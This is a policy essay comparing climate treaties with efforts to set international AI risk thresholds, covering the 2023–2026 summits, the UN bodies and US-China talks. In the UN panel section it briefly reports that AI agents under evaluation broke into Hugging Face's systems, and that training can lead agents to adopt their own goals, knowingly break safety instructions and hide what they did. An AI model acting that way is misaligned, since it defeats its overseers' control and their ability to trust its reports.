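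*The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial arrangements that shared the cost. But when governments signed the protocol, scientists hadn't yet established what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, although they had suspected since 1974 that CFCs damaged ozone. Firmer evidence came over the following months and helped to justify deeper cuts. A limited agreement on AI might likewise be possible before the science is settled, provided that governments can tighten it later.

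### Kyoto had binding targets but no penalty for leaving

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the industrial countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. Each had its own binding target. China, India and other developing countries had none, and the treaty imposed no trade penalties on countries that stayed out.

The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none. In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that left developing countries without commitments or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated in 2000 that Kyoto would cost the United States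 $325 billion and bring the country $12 billion in benefits.

The American refusal to ratify also gave the remaining states more bargaining power. The treaty could take effect only after industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36%, so almost all the others had to join. Japan, Canada and Russia obtained generous credits for their forests, and Russia ratified only after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

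Kyoto placed no binding limit on China or the United States, the two biggest emitters. China's emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012, and it overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006.

Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but it let them rise well above that level. In December 2011 it announced that it would leave the protocol, and its environment minister said that buying enough credits to comply would have cost 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect sixteen days before the target period ended. Had Canada stayed, it would have had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. But no state had to accept a target for the next period, so Canada could easily have escaped this penalty without leaving.

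The 36 countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol to the end all met their targets, nine of them by buying credits. This is weaker evidence for binding targets than it seems, because emissions in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed along with its economies before the Kyoto conference, and the 2008 financial crisis lowered emissions elsewhere. Canada, which would have missed its target by the most, had also withdrawn.

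### How two degrees became the danger line

The UN climate convention of 1992 committed governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but didn't define the word, just as the Seoul statement didn't define "meaningful" help. EU ministers proposed a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures in 1996. In Copenhagen in 2009, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated an accord that recognised the 2°C limit and included blank tables for countries to enter their own targets. Several states objected, so the full conference only took note of the accord, but governments adopted the 2°C goal in Cancún a year later. Small island states pushed for a stricter goal in Paris, and the agreement reached there aims to keep warming "well below" 2°C while pursuing efforts to stop at 1.5°C.

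Scientists expected damage to grow as temperatures rose, with tipping points that nobody could place exactly, but they had not found that damage would suddenly jump at 2°C. Rival governments, including those of the United States and China, still agreed on 2°C as a limit. Agreement was much easier because the limit didn't specify what any of them had to do.

The Paris Agreement obliges each state to submit a climate plan every five years (Tandon and Keating, 2025, *UNEP*), but not to achieve what the plan promises. On the last day of the talks, American officials noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emissions cuts, which would have created a legal duty and probably required Senate approval. The organisers changed the word to "should" and described the change as a technical correction.

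If each state chooses its own share of an agreed cut in emissions, the shares will almost certainly fall short of the total. Suppose a rich country with 100 million people emits 60 units and a poor country with 400 million emits 90, and they agree to cut their combined emissions to 75. The rich country wants each country to halve its emissions, which would let the rich country emit 30. The poor country wants equal emissions per person, which would let the poor country emit 60. If each follows the rule it prefers, each can say that it has done its fair share, but together they emit 90 units, 15 more than they agreed.

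The actual shortfall is larger. UNEP calculated in October 2026 that the world would need to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to keep a realistic chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If every state kept its pledge, emissions would fall by 11% to 15%. The world would still warm by about 2.6°C this century, compared with 2.8°C under current policies, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported.

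UNEP also changed how it measures the gap, since staying near 1.5°C throughout is no longer possible. The official goal is the same, but the new scenario is more lenient and allows warming to peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C before falling. Pledges for 2035 are 16 billion tonnes short of this scenario, according to the UNEP text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). They would have been 25 billion tonnes short of the previous year's scenario.

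The Paris Agreement may still have helped. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, according to Carbon Brief, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But solar power also became cheaper faster than almost anyone expected, partly because of Chinese industrial policy. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the slowdown came from the agreement.

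The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program records part of this history. Iran, Libya and Yemen are the only other countries outside the agreement, according to VOVWORLD's *US to withdraw from climate deal on Jan. 27, 2026, says UN*. The United States will also leave the 1992 climate convention on 27 February 2027, under the notice in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* describes it as the only country ever to announce that it would leave the convention.

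The United States sent no official delegation to the climate summit in Turkey in November 2026. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that state governors and members of Congress went anyway and promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement "with humility". A Chinese official weighing an American promise on AI could reasonably expect it to last only until the next change of president. Senate approval wouldn't remove that doubt, since the Senate had approved the 1992 climate convention.

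### A goal for the world or a limit on each actor

Warming depends on the sum of everyone's emissions, so a global temperature goal does not limit any one country until governments divide it into national shares. They have never agreed on how to do that.

A capability threshold doesn't have to be divided among countries. If the threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, any model with that ability crosses it, whoever built it. If governments attached a duty to the threshold, it would limit each developer, which is closer to the Montreal Protocol than to the Paris Agreement. The Seoul signatories attached no duty, so for now their agreement resembles the 1992 climate convention.

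A risk threshold for the whole world would bring back the problem of how to divide shares. Suppose governments agreed that AI may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic, and that there are 20 frontier models. If each model got an equal share, about one in 200,000, American companies with 12 of the models would get 60% of the allowance. China would probably ask for equal national shares instead. A cap on each country's total computing power would cause the same dispute. Governments can avoid it by setting a threshold that applies to each model separately.

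Even a uniform threshold would affect the leading country first, and it would depend more on participation than a climate agreement does. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimates that American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement adds about 0.1°C of warming. Other countries' cuts still help, whereas a single open-weight model from outside an AI agreement could cancel most of the benefit of the members' restraint.

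### Whether a club could bring rivals in

Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries willing to charge a minimum price for carbon form a club and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, as in Barrett's, only small groups hold together without penalties. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent is enough to bring in nearly every country, but at $100 it is hard to keep the club together even with a 10% tariff. A demanding limit may therefore need a stronger penalty than a modest one.

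The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* also recommends that climate agreements copy the Montreal Protocol's use of trade measures. It argues that the protocol's trade ban removed the competitive advantage of staying outside the agreement. The council campaigns for carbon charges at the border, so it has an interest in this reading, but the incentives in the CFC example support the argument.

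Trade penalties, however, need a coalition that is dominant from the start. If members account for only 20% of an outsider's trade in the earlier example, exclusion costs it 6 units while joining costs 12, so it stays out and may retaliate. Montreal started with the United States and the European Community, which together had most of the producers and customers. No comparable group exists for carbon. The EU began applying a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods in 2026, over objections from India, China and others.

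The United States and China together could form a dominant coalition on AI. They build nearly all the frontier models, and most other countries need their models or American chips. But the coalition can't use its combined weight to recruit either country, because it needs both to have that weight. American export controls already restrict China's access to advanced chips, so the United States has less left to threaten in any negotiation over a threshold. It could instead offer to relax the controls as a side payment for restraint.

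Offering China chips would be harder than making the payments under the Montreal Protocol. Money to convert an Indian refrigerator factory didn't make India a more dangerous rival, whereas chips would help Chinese companies catch up. An American president could reasonably see the chips as a greater risk than the models the agreement was meant to restrain. Safety research, testing equipment or access to medical models would be easier to offer, but China might not value them enough.

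Trade penalties also need something that officials can stop at the border. Customs officers can turn away a refrigerator, but people can download an open-weight model from almost anywhere. Members would have to withhold chips, cloud computing or access to their markets instead, which would put less pressure on a developer that already had enough chips and gave its models away.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

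The three problems differ in ways that affect which kind of agreement could work.

| | Ozone chemicals | Greenhouse gases | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources | A small number of chemical companies | Most businesses and households | A few companies, mostly American or Chinese |
| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | Months |
| Measurement by outsiders | Air samples | Fuel records and satellites | Testing, usually after release |
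| Cost of restraint to a state | A little money | A lot of money | Money and perhaps security |

The small number of developers is the best reason to expect limits on AI to be easier to agree on than limits on emissions. Governments wouldn't have to change how billions of people travel and heat their homes, and an agreement between two governments could cover most frontier development.

AI limits, however, would be much harder to verify than limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned CFC was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the excess to eastern China. The Chinese authorities increased enforcement, and emissions soon fell. Scientists had discovered the problem without inspecting any factories. An unreleased AI model leaves no such trace in the air, so a government would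 depend on spies, inspections or the developer's honesty.

Security may be a bigger obstacle. A country that cut CFCs more than its neighbours might lose some sales, but it didn't have to fear that they would use that advantage to defeat it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also notes that AI moves faster than climate change and has more immediate competitive consequences.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold forbids. For most customers, such as banks and software companies, a model that can't explain how to make a pathogen is a nearly perfect substitute for one that can, though some biologists would lose useful help. A pathogen threshold is therefore fairly close to the ban on CFCs. A cap on general ability is much more like a limit on fossil fuels before cheap alternatives existed, because customers, companies and armies all want the ability itself.

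*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws a different lesson from the climate record, that AI governance needs scientific support and rules that governments can update. It cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports bring together the work of thousands of scientists. A similar body might help governments agree on where a danger begins. But the panel's reports didn't settle how much each country should cut its emissions, and probably couldn't have, because that dispute was about fairness and money.

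In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a more detailed plan, in which China and the members of NATO sign an agreement to cap training compute. Finke borrows the Vienna Convention's approach of agreeing first and working out the difficult conditions later. But the convention left CFCs unrestricted in the meantime, which Finke considers too slow for AI, so the compute cap would apply at once. A new organisation would have up to five years to propose conditions for relaxing it.

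Finke would let a state leave on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. The clause would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would also give rivals little time to respond before a member left. Finke expects a damaged reputation to be the main penalty for cheating, but that prospect did not keep Canada in the Kyoto Protocol. The Montreal Protocol also lets members leave on a year's notice once they have been bound for four years. None has done so, probably because a state that left would lose trade and gain very little.

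## AI summits and the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

The texts governments have signed on AI are much weaker than the agreement Finke imagines. The main ones come from four summits, held in Britain, South Korea, France and India between November 2023 and February 2026. None is binding, but together they are the best record of what many governments are willing to sign.

| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Thresholds |
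|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | A plan to identify them |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | Did not sign | Signed | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Signed | Signed | None |

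Only two of these four texts have both American and Chinese signatures, and neither of those two contains a threshold or a plan to set one. But four texts are too few to establish a pattern, and the reasons for the missing signatures differ.

### Bletchley

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They set no threshold, and they agreed that countries might classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which left each government free to set its own thresholds.

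According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some participants suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous once it reached certain capability thresholds. Each threshold would act as a "gate", and developers would have to prove the model safe before releasing it. Another suggestion was that governments could limit how often a machine may fail, much as aviation regulators do. Participants agreed that common safety standards should be scientifically measurable, and left the more ambitious ideas for later summits. The summary doesn't identify who made which suggestion, so it isn't evidence that either the US or Chinese government wanted gates.

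### The wording of the Seoul statement

Six months later, ministers said in the AI Seoul Summit statement that they planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations".

The governments didn't define "severe". They listed factors that an assessment might consider, including a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its safeguards and its reach, but attached no quantities to them. "Appropriate" is just as open to interpretation, since governments could disagree about whether training a model to refuse certain requests counts as a safeguard if users can undo that training.

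The ministers gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and an ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without human permission. Almost any government would want to prevent these things, whoever had built the model. The ministers left out help for a state's own weapons programme, and also cyberattacks, which had been a special concern at Bletchley. They may have left out cyberattacks because governments carry them out themselves, though the statement contains no explanation.

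The plan was also looser than the British announcement suggested. The UK government told the press that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", a phrase that does not appear in the Seoul statement. The ministers had only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" with companies, academics and civil society before the next summit, in France. A government could sign the statement without accepting any particular threshold, or even that there would be a common one. The ministers assigned nobody to draft the proposals, and the summit was less than nine months away. By comparison, the 2°C climate limit took fourteen years to get from EU ministers to a UN decision.

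China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, and the British announcement gave no reason. China's absence does not establish that it objected to thresholds, though it may have. Brazil and Ireland also signed at Bletchley and are missing from the Seoul list, although the EU, to which Ireland belongs, did sign. The Seoul statement also covered other matters that China might have disliked, such as outside evaluation of models and cooperation among national AI safety institutes. China did not yet have such an institute.

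### The companies' promise

The day before the ministers' statement, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta from the United States, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Before the French summit, each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company could reduce them enough.

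The companies' thresholds serve a different purpose from the ministers'. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, explained that companies would set thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while governments would work out where risks become severe. The governments' threshold concerns the danger without safeguards, so a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen crosses it. That model crosses a company's threshold only if safeguards can't reduce the remaining risk enough, in which case the companies promised not to develop or deploy it.

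The commitments leave each company to choose its own thresholds. Each company should take advice from its home government "as appropriate" and respect the international agreements that government has joined, but none of those agreements contained an AI threshold. If Zhipu consulted Beijing and OpenAI consulted Washington, they could set different thresholds and both still comply with the commitments.

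Not every company kept to the timetable, though the companies still did far more than the governments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twenty companies that had joined the commitments by March 2025, but only twelve companies with a published policy. At least eight of the twenty therefore had no published policy a month after the French summit.

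### Paris

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much more of it to investment and innovation. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped the summit would continue the work begun at Bletchley. He wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence and security think tank RUSI, that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk. The new international scientific report on AI safety, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, was relegated to a back room, and researchers and companies presented their work on security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

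The Paris summit's final statement had 61 signatories, including China, India and France, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. They promised to make AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable, but set no threshold. The proposals planned in Seoul did not appear.

The Biden administration had signed the Seoul statement, but Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. His vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had insisted on a text that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. They still refused to sign, reportedly because they disliked the text's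 emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and inclusion.

The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal adequately with hard questions of national security. RUSI's commentary *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* treats the refusal as a possible defence of what Britain had started at Bletchley. But a British AI trade body welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with the Americans, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington. A government may therefore refuse to sign because it wants a stronger text, a weaker one, or good relations with another government that hasn't signed.

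### New Delhi

The fourth summit was the first in the Global South. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that it brought a $200 billion boost. Ninety countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development endorsed the summit's declaration. The countries included the United States, China, Britain, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

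Governments at war with each other could all accept the text because it commits them to almost nothing. The words "risk", "safety" and "threshold" do not appear in the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). Most of the text concerns access to AI, skills, science, energy and economic growth. On security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and agreed that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. The projects they listed, such as a shared collection of testing tools, are also voluntary.

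These summits produced no common threshold. By December 2026, nearly two years after their own deadline, the Seoul ministers had not published a number, a test or a definition of "severe". The EU's compute threshold applies in 27 countries, but it comes from EU law rather than the Seoul plan.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel assess the evidence. Governments discuss what to do at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where companies and civil society also take part.

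The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said policymakers need good evidence but may run out of time to act if they wait until it is clear. This problem applies directly to risk thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said science couldn't guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

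That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel studied the case in its first short report, which it summarised in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its simplest explanation was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. This is close to the second danger that the Seoul ministers had named, and two years later there was still no agreed way to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that the problem of governing AI was moving from models to agents, so a threshold based on testing a model alone could miss dangers that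 depend on the model's tools and access.

The panel can give governments a shared account of the danger, but its authority depends on their accepting it as impartial. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. Meeting both needs would be hard if the panel found a particular capability intolerable, since that finding would hurt the companies of one or two powerful members.

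The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, with 170 countries taking part. The participants called for adaptive governance, a smaller digital divide and a move from abstract ethics to implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Joris de Mooij reports in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that child protection stood out among the themes in the chairs' summary. De Mooij thinks including every country is both the UN's strength and its main difficulty, because it gives an agreement legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the least willing countries will accept. This difficulty matters more than usual for frontier AI, because the consent of other countries can't replace that of the United States and China.

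More than two years after the Seoul summit, the co-leads of the Dialogue's work on safety were still calling for thresholds. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argued that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against "agreed thresholds of what they can do". They also asked the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the companies' Seoul commitments.

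The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek "common understandings on priority areas" for a wider UN review that September, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The first chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. Agreeing on a numerical threshold would be several steps beyond the new chairs' task.

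### Rival ideas of who should be in charge

The United States opposes giving the UN such a role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the scientific panel's members.

This position rules out an international agency that sets and enforces limits. It doesn't necessarily rule out matching national rules, a hotline for incidents, or a deal between the United States and China, which have held their own talks on AI. The American signature on the New Delhi declaration is consistent with this position because the declaration respects national sovereignty and creates no authority over anyone.

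China, by contrast, has started its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. It aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. None of the aims Xinhua listed involves a threshold. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony, which gave the project some standing beyond its members.

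Of the six founding members Xinhua named (China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia), only Indonesia had signed the Seoul statement. The organisation could help China persuade countries that use Chinese models to accept common rules, which would matter if Beijing ever wanted a threshold, but it is much less likely to bring in the United States. A threshold written in Shanghai would also face suspicion that China had designed it to suit Chinese companies, just as Beijing might suspect one written by Washington and its allies.

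### Why the Seoul promise failed

One explanation is that governments' interests diverged. The best evidence is American conduct in Paris, where the new administration openly put growth ahead of safety and reportedly demanded that the hosts remove a reference to existential risk. China's missing signature in Seoul may be further evidence, but rivalry with China can't explain everything. The 27 governments that signed the Seoul plan, most of them on good terms with one another, didn't need China's consent to publish a draft. The American administration that signed it remained in office for eight of the nearly nine months between Seoul and Paris. Its officials may have expected the election to undo their work, but they could still have started it under the plan.

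Gaps in the science made thresholds harder to agree on, but they were probably not the main obstacle. The Seoul ministers wrote that they needed to advance the science of AI safety and gather more data, and the UN panel was still describing large gaps in 2026. Uncertainty about where a danger begins also destroyed cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. But the companies faced the same uncertainty, and a dozen of them published policies within ten months of the summit. The comparison is a little unfair to governments, since a company can write a vague threshold without consulting anyone and change it a year later. However, researchers learned a good deal about testing models between 2024 and 2026, so if missing science had been the main obstacle, the New Delhi text should have been more specific about thresholds than the Seoul one, but it left them out. Governments had also settled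 on limits of 150 kilotons for nuclear tests and 2°C for warming without proof that danger began there.

The change of agenda explains the outcome in Paris better than the state of the science does. The French hosts gave risk a minor place at the summit, and no minister had a duty to bring the proposals back. This was partly a conflict of interests, because France wanted investment and India wanted wider access to AI. But a government that would rather discuss investment, unlike one that fears losing a race, gives up little by accepting a narrow limit on AI help with pathogens, and it might return to the subject after a bad enough accident. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected in 2025 that a major security incident might have this effect. The Hugging Face break-in, which did far less damage than a released pathogen would, led to a UN report and renewed calls for common rules, but no threshold in the months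 that followed.

Weak commitment and changed priorities explain more of the failure to agree on thresholds than rivalry between governments does. The reported disputes in Paris were about existential risk, the environment, diversity and the UN. Nobody is known to have proposed a specific threshold at any of the four summits, so no government had to accept or reject one.

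## Talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have also held bilateral talks on AI. These have produced two pledges about human control of weapons and a promise to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no published risk threshold.

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to technology. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The American experts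 would have learned little from comparing model-testing methods with these diplomats.

In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This red line restricts what armed forces do, regardless of what their models can do. Both countries probably gave up little, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and neither offered the other a way to check compliance. The Asia Society roadmap, written before the 2026 dialogue, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached. The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump replaced Biden.

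Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced on the government website gov.cn that the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time, but Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, largely confirmed the plan in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

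### New York and Washington

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks mainly about trade. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which reports only that the two teams discussed it.

Two days earlier, CNN had reported a near-accident from the spring, which is retold in a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"). During the conflict with Iran, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The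 Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

The dates don't support the commentary's suggestion that this story led to the AI talks. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) had already reported on 16 September that AI was on the weekend's agenda. The incident itself may have had some influence if officials knew about it before the public did, but neither government has linked it to the talks.

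Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House listed the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry published its own list in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are almost the same.

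| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Neither text defines an incident. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text never uses the term. The Trump administration uses it to mean all AI, whereas researchers use it for systems far beyond human ability. A Chinese official who took "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense could conclude that no existing model can cause one. A one-sentence definition would prevent this, but the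 governments haven't published one.

Other items appear in only one government's statement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, attributes to the White House statement Chinese purchases of American coal and a promise to work on rare-earth supplies, and to the Chinese statement a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. The memorandum is also relevant to AI. If American forces had boarded the cargo ship, officials would have had to decide whether to use the military line or the AI line to deal with the mistake, and neither line was ready.

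On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo whether the new channel reflected American thinking, since China had always favoured multilateral rules. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) ("China's foreign ministry on the China-US AI dialogue"). Beijing apparently sees the bilateral talks as an addition to its UN policy that required no concessions.

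### The exchange due in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would move the dialogue forward. Bessent also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and the plan contained no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

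The part about testing is most relevant to a shared threshold. If each government knew how the other measured a model's help with pathogens, the two could at least tell whether they disagreed about the danger or about how to measure it. But exchanging practices is well short of running the same evaluation, and the only promise in the September texts is to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

By 17 November, neither government had announced a date for the exchange. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. At the wider summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, Trump opposed global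 rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). This pledge would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker because the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention it. Bessent described its scope in two ways, first as "any military decisions" and then as the launch of any "major military operation". An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself might break the first version but not the second. A week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work,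 as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The cargo-ship case shows how little such a pledge might require. People were involved at every stage: one asked the chatbot, others believed its answer, and others prepared to board the ship. American forces would have met the pledge even if they had boarded it. Somebody experienced prevented the boarding by checking the evidence, and a useful rule would have to require such a check.

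No public record has emerged of a separate AI dialogue session in November, with a date, a list of participants or a result. Officials may have met in private, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they promised. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the incident channel would need

A threshold for reporting incidents is the smallest one two rivals could share, but the US-China channel doesn't include one yet. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That would let each government warn the other but wouldn't require it to. A threshold would matter only if both governments accepted that they have to report certain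 events.

The two governments would first have to decide which AI incidents require notification. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. That definition worked without a numerical threshold, partly because a nuclear detonation is hard to confuse with anything else. An AI version might cover any malfunction that the other country could mistake for an attack, such as an American AI agent breaking into a Chinese power company without instructions to do so. This definition would fit Bessent's stated aim of preventing misunderstandings.

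A definition limited to incidents that could be mistaken for an attack would leave out the pathogen case, however. If police find a half-grown culture and a long chat log in a garage in Ohio, Beijing would not mistake it for an attack, but it would still want to know which model helped and how, so that it could look for similar cases in China. A channel meant to warn of common dangers therefore needs a second definition, covering incidents that could also happen in the other country. This definition would cover far more events and require more technical detail about each.

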